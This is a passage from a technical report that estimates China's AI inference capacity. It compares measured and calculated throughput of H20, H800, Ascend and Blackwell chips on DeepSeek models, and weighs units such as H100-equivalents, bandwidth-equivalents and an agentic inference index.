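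Uneven loads explain part of the gap. In a test that DeepSeek also published, an H800 processed 7,839 input tokens per second, or 29% of its peak. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* suggests that the work in that test was spread almost perfectly among the experts. The network is probably another cause. R1 is slightly too large for one H800 server, so DeepSeek has to divide it among several. Each chip can send only about 50 GB/s between servers, a quarter of the speed of the link inside a server.

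### H20s at Ant Group

Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, serves R1 on H20s, and its engineers have published unusually detailed results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, describe a set-up in which single eight-chip servers do prefill and pairs of servers share decode. With 4,096-token inputs, a prefill server processes 16,500 tokens per second. Decode output depends on how long Ant lets users wait between tokens:

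| Longest wait between tokens | Users per chip | Output per chip, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 70 ms | 48 | 714 |
| 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| 30 ms | 12 | 423 |

The next table compares Ant's results with published figures for other chips, collected in the CloudMatrix384 paper. The tests all used R1 with about 4,000 tokens of input or context, while DeepSeek's live service handled a mixture of V3 and R1 requests. The share of peak arithmetic counts only arithmetic on the model's parameters, and including attention would add somewhat more than a tenth.

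| Chip | Measured by | Prefill per chip, tokens/s | Share of peak 8-bit arithmetic in prefill | Decode per chip, tokens/s | Speed per user, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Ant Group, test | 2,060 | 52% | 675 | 21 |
| H800 | DeepSeek, live service | 4,026 | 15% | 1,850 | 20–22 |
| H800 | DeepSeek, test | 7,839 | 29% | 2,325 | 20 |
| H100 | SGLang developers, test | 6,288 | 24% | 2,172 | 18 |
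| Ascend 910C | Huawei, test | 5,655 | 28% | 1,943 | 20 |

The H20 is the only chip that comes close to the assumed 65%. Its logic is slow enough that the memory and links can keep it supplied with data, and R1 fits inside a single H20 server. For models like R1, this suggests cutting the formulas' prefill estimates by about a fifth for the H20 and by at least half for the H800. With those cuts, an H20 has about a quarter of an H800's prefill speed, compared with 15% on paper.

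In decode with R1, the H20 reaches only 29% to 36% of the H800's output at about the same speed per user. On bandwidth alone, the H20 should outperform the H800, as it did in the calculations for V4-Flash.

The likely reason is that R1's attention requires a lot of arithmetic. Its layer sizes imply roughly 80 billion operations per token for attention at 5,000 tokens of context, on top of the 74 billion for the parameters. The total is about five times what V4-Flash needs. Zhang and colleagues found that the H20 ran short of arithmetic at large batch sizes, so it could serve only 32 users per chip within 50 milliseconds, while DeepSeek's H800 test had 128 users per chip. The H20 should therefore be strong at decoding V4-Flash even though it is mediocre at decoding R1.

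Adding chips to a decode group does not solve this. When Ant's engineers went from 16 H20s to 32, output fell from 675 to 585 tokens per second per chip, with 32 users per chip in both cases. Only about a quarter of the traffic between experts stayed on the fast links inside servers, down from half.

Ant runs two prefill servers for each pair of decode servers. Across all 32 chips, its 50-millisecond service averages about 340 output tokens per second per chip, roughly a third of the average for DeepSeek's H800 fleet. This comparison overstates the H800s' advantage because more than half of their input came from caches.

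Tencent engineers reported a much higher figure for DeepSeek on H20s, more than 15,800 tokens per second within the same 50-millisecond limit, according to BestHub's *How DeepSeek Achieved 15,800+ Tokens/s*. They also reported 212 requests per minute, or about 4,500 tokens per request. That is a lot for output alone, so the 15,800 figure probably includes input tokens. If so, it isn't comparable with Ant's decode figures.

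### Coding agents on Hopper and Blackwell

Older chips did far worse in a June 2026 benchmark by the firm Artificial Analysis, which replayed recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and counted how many AI agents each system could run at once. The H200 supported 1.4 agents per chip and the GB300 supported 57.5, about 41 times as many. This fits Nvidia's claim of up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt, because a GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200.

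The chips' specifications suggest a much smaller gap. A GB300 has 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth, twice its memory and a little over twice its FP8 arithmetic rate. The generations are also much closer in ordinary chat-style tests. SGLang's developers served DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on 96 H100s with 2,000-token inputs and got 22,300 output tokens per second from each eight-chip server, or about 2,800 per chip, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 per chip for the GB200, 2.7 times the H100's rate.

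AgentPerf is a harder test because it sets strict limits on both speed and waiting time. Inputs average about 27,000 tokens and run to 131,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) lists three service levels, at 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second, with maximum waits for the first token of 10, 5 and 3 seconds respectively. Three-quarters of requests must meet the speed target and 95% must meet the waiting limit. A server that falls just short must run fewer agents to pass, so a modest hardware disadvantage can lead to a very large gap in the number of agents served.

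The H200's bandwidth is low enough that an eight-chip server needs about 70 milliseconds to read all of V4-Pro's parameters, after the corrections from the formulas. In a large batch, each agent would get around 13 tokens per second, below even the slowest target. To go faster, the operator can draft several tokens at a time or run so few agents that each step uses only some of the experts. A rack of 72 GB300s splits the reading among all its chips and needs about 5 milliseconds.

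Memory widens the gap further. V4-Pro takes up about 800 GB of an H200 server's 1,128 GB, which leaves about 40 GB per chip for caches. A GB300 rack could hold four copies of the model and still have more than 240 GB per chip left. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured a similar effect on newer chips. Eight B300s have about 50% more memory than eight B200s, but they could cache almost twice as many tokens (43 million compared with 22 million) because the model takes up the same amount of space on both.

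Quilici and colleagues found the H200 competitive with the B200 per dollar when few users shared it. With more users, it ran out of HBM, and moving caches to the host computer's ordinary memory caused unreasonable delays.

Some of the 41-fold gap also comes from tuning. Nvidia prepared the GB300's configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200's and warned that this configuration might have more room for improvement. Artificial Analysis has since stopped searching for a maximum number of agents and publishes total throughput at a range of speeds, which depends less on a single cut-off.

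The older H800 and A100 would do worse on this test. A pair of H800 servers could hold V4-Pro with about 480 GB to spare, but tokens would have to cross the slow network in almost every layer, and the A100 is slower still. It would be reasonable to assume that either chip could support fewer coding agents on V4-Pro than the H200's 1.4, and possibly none at the higher speeds.

Dividing China's whole stock of older chips by 41 would still be a mistake, because their owners can run other workloads on them. vLLM (2025), an open-source serving project, measured 2,200 tokens per second per H200 on a DeepSeek model. Even at the benchmark's top target of 180 tokens per second per agent, 1.4 agents would produce only about 250. Smaller models are also getting better at agent work. According to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek says the July 2026 version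 of V4-Flash, which fits easily on an A100 server, outperforms the preview version of V4-Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks.

### The Ascend 910C and the 60% figure

The most repeated figure for a Chinese chip, from February 2025, is that Huawei's 910C delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* attributes it to DeepSeek's researchers but gives no model, input length, speed per user or number of chips. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* traces the reports to a Chinese outlet called AGI Hunt. Qi's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* identifies AGI Hunt as a WeChat account and words the claim as "up to 60 percent".

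The number comes from a social media post about tests that nobody can reproduce. The press reports also said that SMIC made the chip's dies, but at least some came from TSMC. The number has spread anyway, and in 2026 Tom's Hardware was still citing it as DeepSeek's testing. It may fairly describe how the chip ran some workload on early software, but it can't support an estimate of national inference capacity.

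Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper, published in June 2025 with the AI cloud company SiliconFlow, is much better evidence. The engineers served R1 on 256 chips of a 384-chip Huawei system, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. By the figures in the table above, each 910C achieved about 90% of an H100's throughput in both stages. That is close to the 910C's share of the H100's memory bandwidth (96%) and well above its share of the H100's arithmetic rate (76%).

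The 90% is probably near the top of what 910Cs achieve. Huawei tuned its own system and compared it with other teams' published results for Nvidia chips, instead of testing both under the same conditions. In decode, the system drafted one extra token at each step, and the engineers assumed 70% of the drafts would be correct, as SGLang's developers had done for the H100. The measured prefill rate was 5,655 tokens per second, and the headline rate of 6,688 is based on an assumption of perfect balance among the experts.

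Performance also depends on how the chips are connected. Huawei's system joins all its chips through one fast network, and the engineers used it to put one expert on each of the 320 dies in the decode group. An operator with 910Cs in ordinary eight-chip servers would have to send most of the traffic between dies over slower links. For a model like R1, 60% to 90% of an H100's performance seems a reasonable estimate for the 910C, with the upper half of that range for chips in these large systems. Newer models that rely on FP8 or FP4 could lower that share, since the 910C supports neither.

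The engineers converted R1 to INT8 and tested it on 16 benchmarks, where it never scored more than 0.75 points below DeepSeek's official service. This is good evidence that a large model can lose little quality when converted to INT8, the format the A100 needs to reach its full speed.

### DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published live data from Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT. The chips were serving V4.1-Flash to paying customers, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, according to IT之家's report on the company's statement. DeepSeek compared the results with those of an unnamed competitor, which industry observers take to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*.

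| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell chip | Ascend as a share of Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill per chip, tokens/s | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode per chip | – | – | about 42% |
| Speed per user, tokens/s | 138 | 239 | 58% |
| Median wait for first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | – |
| Revenue per chip per hour, off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 37% |

The prefill rates come from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* and the decode share from UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. TecnoAndroid puts the 950DT's peak FP8 rate at 17% of a GB200's. Using Nvidia's usual rating of about 5,000 TFLOPS for the GB200, it would be 21%. On either figure, the Huawei chip performs much better than its peak arithmetic rate suggests. Its decode rate is 42% of the GB200's, close to the 50% ratio of their memory bandwidths.

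As with the H20 and H800, the slower chip runs prefill at a larger share of its peak arithmetic speed, but its peak is so much lower that it still processes input more slowly. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token, so the measured speeds correspond to about 40% of peak arithmetic on the 950DT and about 25% on the Blackwell chip.

The 42% figure somewhat overstates the 950DT's relative performance, because its users received text more slowly than the Blackwell chip's users did, and slower delivery allows larger batches. TecnoAndroid reports that the 950DT reaches only about 30% of a GB200's decode throughput when both are equally responsive. At that setting, the Huawei chip produced about 6,800 tokens per second, with each user receiving 212.

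Caching also helped. DeepSeek found 97.2% of input tokens in its caches, according to HK01, so the chips processed only about 2,700 new tokens of the 98,000 in an average request. The 277-millisecond wait covers only those new tokens. A service with mostly new documents would spend far more time on prefill, where the 950DT is only a third as fast as its rival. In 2025, DeepSeek's H800 fleet found just 56% of its input in the cache.

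The data also cover only about two hours of a high-demand afternoon, when chips are busiest, so a full day's average would probably be lower for both. DeepSeek also had good reason to show Huawei's hardware at its best, since it released software for it the same day. Even so, the published comparison includes the measures on which the 950DT does worse, and live traffic is harder to arrange favourably than a laboratory test. The comparison is the best available evidence of what a well-run service can get from these chips.

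The results fit analysts' earlier estimates. In August, Cunningham estimated from specifications that one GB300 would do the work of 2.9 to 3.3 950DTs in inference. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had used a ratio of four to one in a leaked conversation with investors. The December figures imply a ratio of 2.4 to 3.3, depending on the stage of inference and the speed per user, though the Nvidia chip in that comparison was probably slightly weaker than the GB300.

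A chip's absolute output is harder to predict than the ratio between two chips' outputs, because some errors affect both chips and cancel out in the ratio. Cunningham calculated that a fleet of 16,000 Ascends running V4-Flash had a theoretical capacity of 24 trillion input and output tokens a day. He then cut this to between 11 and 17 trillion to allow for network delays, failures and uneven demand.

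### How software changes a chip's output

A chip runs a model by executing thousands of small programs called kernels, which each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which it began to open to outside developers in August 2025. Most inference software was developed for CUDA, so a company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to pay engineers to adapt it, as Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes.

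Poor kernels can waste nearly all of a chip's capacity. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked V4-Pro on several chips after its release in April. On AMD's MI355X, the model initially produced one or two tokens per second per user. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mainly by replacing slow stand-in code with proper kernels. Nvidia's B200, which had worked well from the start, improved by about 70% in six weeks.

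Huawei has narrowed the software gap quickly. Only CUDA was ready to run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on the day they were released. According to Shan and colleagues, both CUDA and Huawei's CANN were ready for V4 on its first day. TecnoAndroid reports that the 950DT's decode rate has since risen from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second, without any change to the chip, after DeepSeek rewrote kernels and spread the experts over 64 chips instead of 32.

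DeepSeek has released much of this work in DeepInfer, its serving software. The Ascend version requires CANN 9.3 and leaves out the cache system and load balancing that a full service needs, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. Those parts matter a great deal when 97% of the input comes from caches. The smallest efficient installation has 128 chips, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. Other companies may therefore need considerable time and hardware to match DeepSeek's figures.

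Owners of older chips gain little from this. DeepInfer runs on Nvidia's Blackwell generation and Huawei's Ascend 950, but not on Nvidia's A100 or Hopper chips such as the H800 and H20. It also does not support Huawei's older 910B and 910C, of which the company had delivered about 1.25 million by ChinaTalk's count. Quilici and colleagues found similar neglect outside China, where Hopper chips performed poorly on the large Kimi K3 model partly because neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers had concentrated on tuning it for them.

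Companies with enough old hardware can do the tuning themselves. At Ant, new attention kernels raised the H20's decode output by 17% with large batches, and overlapping computation with communication added another 8% to 10%. Gains like these save a lot of money each day on a cluster the size of Ant's, but a company with a few hundred A100s has much less reason to pay for the same work.

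## Choosing a unit to add different chips together

China's stock includes A100s, H20s, Ascends and many other chips, so adding them up requires a common unit. The choice of unit can change the total more than uncertainty about the number of chips can. China's legally bought Nvidia chips equal about 440,000 H100s by peak arithmetic rate but about 2.1 million by memory bandwidth.

### Converting the same chips twice

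The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its peak arithmetic rate divided by that of an H100. ChinaTalk uses eight-bit rates, and the H100's is 1,979 TFLOPS. An A100 counts as 624 ÷ 1,979, or 0.32 H100e, and an H20 as 296 ÷ 1,979, or 0.15. Sixteen-bit rates give the same values for both chips.

A second unit, the H100-bandwidth-equivalent, is a chip's memory bandwidth divided by the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The table gives both values for the four chips that make up nearly all of China's legal purchases.

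| Chip | Chips bought | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth relative to H100 | Total bandwidth-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 120,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 74,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 | 4.00 | 1.19 | 1,785,000 |
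| Total | 1,931,000 | | 440,000 | | | 2,095,000 |

The H100e column, recomputed here from the chips' specifications, matches ChinaTalk's conversions. ChinaTalk's published total for legal purchases is slightly higher, at just over 460,000, because it includes AMD's chips.

Mistakes in the specifications could shift these totals. Nvidia also sold a 40-gigabyte A100 with a bandwidth of only about 1.6 terabytes per second. If all the A100s and A800s were like that, the bandwidth total would fall by about 2%. Mixing data-sheet rates with and without sparsity is a more serious error. The H100's rate with sparsity is twice its ordinary rate, so dividing another chip's ordinary rate by it gives half the correct H100e.

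The bandwidth total is nearly five times the arithmetic total because the H20s supply half of the arithmetic total and 85% of the bandwidth total. The number of H20s matters much less than the choice of unit. Uncertainty about Nvidia's prices puts that number between 1.24 million and 1.79 million, which changes the bandwidth total only from 1.8 million to 2.4 million.

The unit also changes which chips look most important. Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs come to about 700,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count, 60% more than the legal Nvidia stock. By bandwidth, they equal about 900,000 H100s, less than half the legal Nvidia stock.

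The same thing happens with smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 of them, or about 660,000 H100e. Even if each had the bandwidth of a B300, they would equal only 1.1 million H100s by bandwidth, about half the legal chips' total.

### What each unit leaves out

H100e is a theoretical comparison. Epoch AI notes that it does not account for memory, software, the type of work, the speed each user receives or the number of chips that share a fast network.

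H100e is also ambiguous for the newest chips. Epoch AI calculates it from total processing performance, which is the arithmetic rate multiplied by the number of bits. For most chips, halving the bits doubles the rate, so the score is the same in every format. But a B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so it counts as 2.3 H100e when scored in FP8 and 3.4 when scored in FP4.

Comparisons between companies also depend on the unit. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, Huawei will produce a quarter as many chips as Nvidia (1.5 million versus 5.9 million) but less than 4% as much computing power (880,000 H100e versus 23 million). Most of the Nvidia chips have at least 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so Huawei's share of the combined bandwidth is at most roughly 8%.

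The B300's advantage per dollar also depends on the unit, as well as on the prices assumed. Epoch AI assumed that a B300 costs $40,000 and an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar. By September, Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT, and at that price the B300 also offers almost twice the bandwidth per dollar.

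Bandwidth-equivalents ignore the arithmetic needed for prefill, which is the opposite of H100e's fault. They also ignore memory capacity, which limits how many users a server can handle at once.

### Counting tokens from a fixed model

A more direct unit is the number of tokens per second a chip produces with one model under stated conditions. The next table converts the legal Nvidia stock again, using the speeds calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the test results for R1. An H800 counts as one H100 because the two have the same logic and memory.

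| Basis of comparison | A100 or A800 | H20 | Whole stock, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 0.32 | 0.15 | 440,000 |
| V4-Flash, whole requests (calculated) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 390,000 |
| R1 (measured) | – | 0.31–0.33 | about 600,000, without the A100s and A800s |
| V4-Flash, decode only, 256 users per server (calculated) | 0.65 | 1.16 | 2.05 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.61 | 1.19 | 2.1 million |

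H100e is fairly accurate for V4-Flash when each server handles whole requests, because arithmetic speed limits output. It understates the H20 by about half on R1, where the H20 reaches a larger share of its peak rate than faster chips do.

Bandwidth gives almost the right answer for decode, but only if other machines do the prefill. By the same calculations, one H800 server could do prefill for between three and four H20 servers. The legally bought H800s could therefore support fewer than a third of the H20s, even if they did nothing else. To get the full 2 million, China would have to use many of its Ascends or smuggled chips for prefill.

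A figure in tokens per second also depends on the length of the requests. Epoch AI's estimate of what the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce with Kimi K2.6 falls by 70% when inputs grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, and fortyfold when they grow to 128,000.

The number of simultaneous users matters just as much. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five simultaneous requests, it produced about 800 tokens per second, or 161 per user.

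Measuring goodput, the number of requests per second that a system completes within set limits on waiting time, can help avoid misleading totals. If an operator accepts more requests than the hardware can handle, total tokens may keep rising while goodput falls.

Totals that mix input and output tokens can also mislead. Google said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second, a figure that Epoch AI thinks very likely includes both. If inputs were eight times as long as outputs, Google would be generating only about 130 million output tokens per second.

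### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), published in November 2026, estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once in long sessions, with the GB300 as its unit. It compares chips by their memory and the communication between chips, as well as their arithmetic.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes an index in which each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The calculation uses each chip's arithmetic rate, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, link speed and support for low-precision formats.

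This is a demanding version of real agent work. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes recorded coding sessions in which the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In its example of a request late in a session, the server reads about 235,000 tokens from the cache and processes only 1,600 new ones.

Older chips score very low on this index. A GB300 counts as about 25 H100s, although its eight-bit arithmetic rate is only 2.5 times as high, according to Nexithon Technologies. It counts as eight H200s, so an H200 counts as about three H100s even though both have the same logic.

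The H200's memory is only about 43% faster than the H100's, so its larger capacity must account for much of that threefold difference. Kimi K2.6's parameters, for example, take up 500 GB, which leaves 140 GB free on a server with eight H100s and 628 GB on one with eight H200s. At 262,000 tokens per request, each cache needs about 9 GB, so the H100 server has room for 15 requests and the H200 server has room for 68.

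Links between chips matter for similar reasons. SemiAnalysis notes that operators of agent services have to move caches efficiently between chips and servers, or send each conversation to a server that already holds its cache. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores 1.9 times as high as a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though both use the same silicon.

The H20's memory capacity and bandwidth are both between those of the H100 and the H200, so its value on the index is probably between one twenty-fifth and one-eighth of a GB300, or lower if its slow logic limits performance. China's 1.5 million H20s would then equal at most about 190,000 GB300s, and perhaps only 60,000. Measured by bandwidth alone, they would equal 750,000.

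The index measures the hardware's potential, so it can overstate real output, as it did in Epoch AI's test of a GB300. It also leaves out software maturity, an area where Nvidia's chips have an advantage over Huawei's.

### Why agentic capacity grew faster than compute

Li (2026) found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its eight-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both figures cover all AI chips sold up to each date. Uncertainty about sales gives the 4.6 figure a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1.

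The difference comes from which chips were added. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's eight-bit computing power by mid-2026 but 73% of its agentic capacity, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Google's newest chip, the TPU v7, provided another 14%. All other AI chips ever sold, including the A100, H100, H20 and Ascend, provided the remaining 13%.

The growth rates also show how much the new chips differ from the old ones. If agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, chips sold that year provided 78% of the final total, compared with 62% for eight-bit computing power. Per unit of eight-bit computing power, the new chips therefore had about 2.3 times as much agentic capacity as the chips already in place.

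Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. The next gain per chip is also smaller, at 2.2 times from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, compared with eight times from the H200 to the GB300.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity, for a fixed model and request length, was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. It used the growth rate of the chips' total arithmetic capacity because their total memory bandwidth was growing faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year, and it reasoned that the slower of the two would limit growth in the long term.

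None of these worldwide rates applies to China, whose stock is mainly Hopper and domestic chips. Blackwells reach China only through smuggling, so it has missed most of the gain from them.

### China's official exaflops

Chinese officials publish totals for "intelligent computing power", the arithmetic capacity of the country's AI data centres, in exaflops (EFLOPS). One EFLOPS is a million TFLOPS. The table also shows how many H100s would provide the same capacity if the totals refer to 16-bit arithmetic.

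| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Equivalent number of H100s at FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 788 | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

The figures come from two government bodies, which may not count the same way. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) takes the end-of-2025 total from a National Data Administration report. The March total comes from a vice-minister of industry and information technology, quoted in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* gives the June 2026 total and the ministry's target for 2030. It also reports a 177% rise in capacity over a year, which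 implies about 788 EFLOPS in June 2025.

Most reports of these totals do not state the precision. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, an anonymous web page, specifies FP16 for the July figure. ChinaTalk's count of about 1.8 million H100e inside China in spring 2026 offers some support for this, because it is close to the 1.9 million that the March total implies at 16 bits. At eight bits, the March total would imply only about 950,000.

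The totals cover data centres in China, with more than 85% of the July capacity in designated national hubs and zones. They should therefore include both foreign and Chinese chips but leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is less clear how officials treat smuggled chips, or when they start to count a new data centre.

The official total rose by about 800 EFLOPS, or 800,000 H100e, in the second half of 2025, but Huawei's output for the entire year was worth only about 550,000 H100e. Officials may have been adding data centres whose chips were delivered much earlier, or counting existing data centres they had previously missed. This increase is therefore a poor guide to how many chips China obtained in those six months.

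An exaflops total is also a poor measure of decode capacity without a list of the chips behind it. One exaflops of H20s takes about 6,800 chips and has eight times the memory bandwidth of one exaflops of H800s, which takes about 1,000.

The most misleading comparison is with the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reported that the 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times China's total on that list, and that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of computing power.

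Much of this gap comes from measuring different things. The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a 64-bit arithmetic test, while China's official figure totals much simpler AI operations. An A100, for example, peaks at 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits but only 19.5 at 64 bits. Experts cited in Particle News' *China claims 1882 exaflops of AI compute far above public tallies* estimate that the official total is equivalent to about 120 to 230 EFLOPS on a Top500-style basis.

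That is still several hundred times China's Top500 total, because the list and the official figure cover different machines. Most AI capacity is in cloud data centres whose owners have no reason to enter a supercomputer ranking, and Chinese institutions have submitted fewer of their top systems. The 6,000-fold gap is therefore not evidence of a hidden reserve of chips.

### Which unit to use

The right unit depends on the work that the chips have to do.

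| Question | Most suitable unit | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| How much training could the chips do? | H100e | Number format, and how many chips share a fast network |
| How many short chats could they serve? | Output tokens per second from a fixed model | Model, request length and speed per user |
| How many long agent sessions could they run? | Inference Performance Index, or agents per chip | Context length and share of input in the cache |
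| What could they deliver with limited power? | Tokens or agents per megawatt | Model and speed per user |

H100e suits training because training depends heavily on arithmetic, although only chips with fast connections can work together on a large model. For short chats, H100e is an acceptable substitute for measurements when none exist, provided each server handles whole requests. Bandwidth-equivalents are useful only for chips that do nothing but decode.

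For long agent sessions, measuring chips by arithmetic rate or bandwidth greatly overstates what old chips can do compared with new ones. An H100 has about 40% of a GB300's arithmetic rate and 42% of its bandwidth, but only 4% of its capacity on the index.

Where electricity is the limit, an old chip takes up power that a new one could use to produce more. Artificial Analysis therefore made agents per megawatt the main measure in its AgentPerf benchmark. Even on a per-megawatt basis, the gap between old and new chips depends heavily on the model. Nvidia reports that, on SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions, a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an H200 server with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as much with the larger Kimi K3. A country with spare electricity and too few chips would do better to compare output per chip.

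## Serving methods that raise the output of existing chips

Operators can get more tokens from the chips they already own by changing how the chips share work, how they store the model or which model they run. Published gains range from a few per cent to more than fivefold, but some of the largest were measured against a weak baseline or apply to only a small part of a fleet.

### Splitting prefill and decode between chip types

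An operator with several kinds of chip can run prefill on those with high arithmetic throughput and decode on those with high memory bandwidth. The prefill chip processes the user's input, builds the KV cache and sends it over the network to the decode chip, which generates the reply.

The approach goes back to *Splitwise* (2023), a Microsoft paper that appeared at a computer architecture conference in June 2024. *Splitwise* compared the A100 and H100 on each stage. The H100's advantage over the A100 is much larger in arithmetic than in bandwidth, so using it for decode wastes much of that advantage. Clusters that split the stages achieved up to 1.4 times the throughput of conventional designs at 20% lower cost, or 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power.

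The gain vanished for batch jobs at high load. When nobody is waiting for an answer, an operator can keep every chip busy with a mixture of prefill and decode, so separating the two adds little. Similarly, in the earlier calculation for V4-Flash, pairing an H800 server with an H20 server raised output by only 7% at 50 milliseconds between tokens, but about 2.5-fold at 25 milliseconds.

Splitting work between chips also requires the weaker chip to do some part of it well. *Cronus* (Liu, Xu and Hu, 2025) paired an A100 with one of two cheaper Nvidia cards, the A10 and the A30, which do less arithmetic per second and have only 24 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the maximum number of requests per second for LLaMA3-8B, a small model, with inputs of about 1,000 tokens.

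| Division of work | A100 + A10 | A100 + A30 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 reads, weaker card writes | 1.31 | 2.93 |
| Weaker card reads, A100 writes | 4.11 | 6.14 |
| Each card handles whole requests | 7.28 | 8.54 |
| Cronus | 7.39 | 8.70 |

When the A10 handled decode, the model's parameters took up about 16 of its 24 gigabytes. That left room for only a few dozen users' caches, so the A100 used 11% of its prefill capacity. When the A10 handled prefill, its slow arithmetic held the A100 to 32% of its decode capacity. These percentages imply that the A100 alone could have handled about six requests per second, so adding the A10 in a plain split made the service slower.

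Cronus gives the weaker card only the first part of each input and leaves the A100 to finish the prefill and do all the decoding. This was 5.6 times as fast as the worst plain split, but hardly faster than letting each card handle whole requests. With a second model, it was about 5% slower. The benefit was shorter waits, with the slowest 1% of first tokens arriving up to 55% sooner. Liu and colleagues warn that the A100 can still become a bottleneck when inputs are short and replies are long.

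The H20's large, fast memory makes it much better suited than the A10 to handling decode when paired with another chip. The smaller data-centre cards that probably make up part of IDC's shipment figures are more like the A10, so an estimate should count only the output they can produce on their own.

### Passing the cache between different makers' chips

China would often have to pair an Nvidia chip with a Chinese one, and different makers' chips arrange the KV cache differently in memory. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. ZTE's software flattens the cache into a single row of numbers before sending it, then rearranges the numbers into the order the receiving chip uses.

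Chen and colleagues tested splitting prefill and decode between chips from two unnamed makers, using Llama2-7B. The prefill chip had 32 gigabytes of memory and 512 TFLOPS. The decode chip had the same memory and arithmetic rate as an A100. Throughput was 17% to 30% higher than when the A100-like chip did both stages. But Chen and colleagues do not state how many chips the baseline used. If they compared two chips with one, even a 30% gain is small for twice as many chips.

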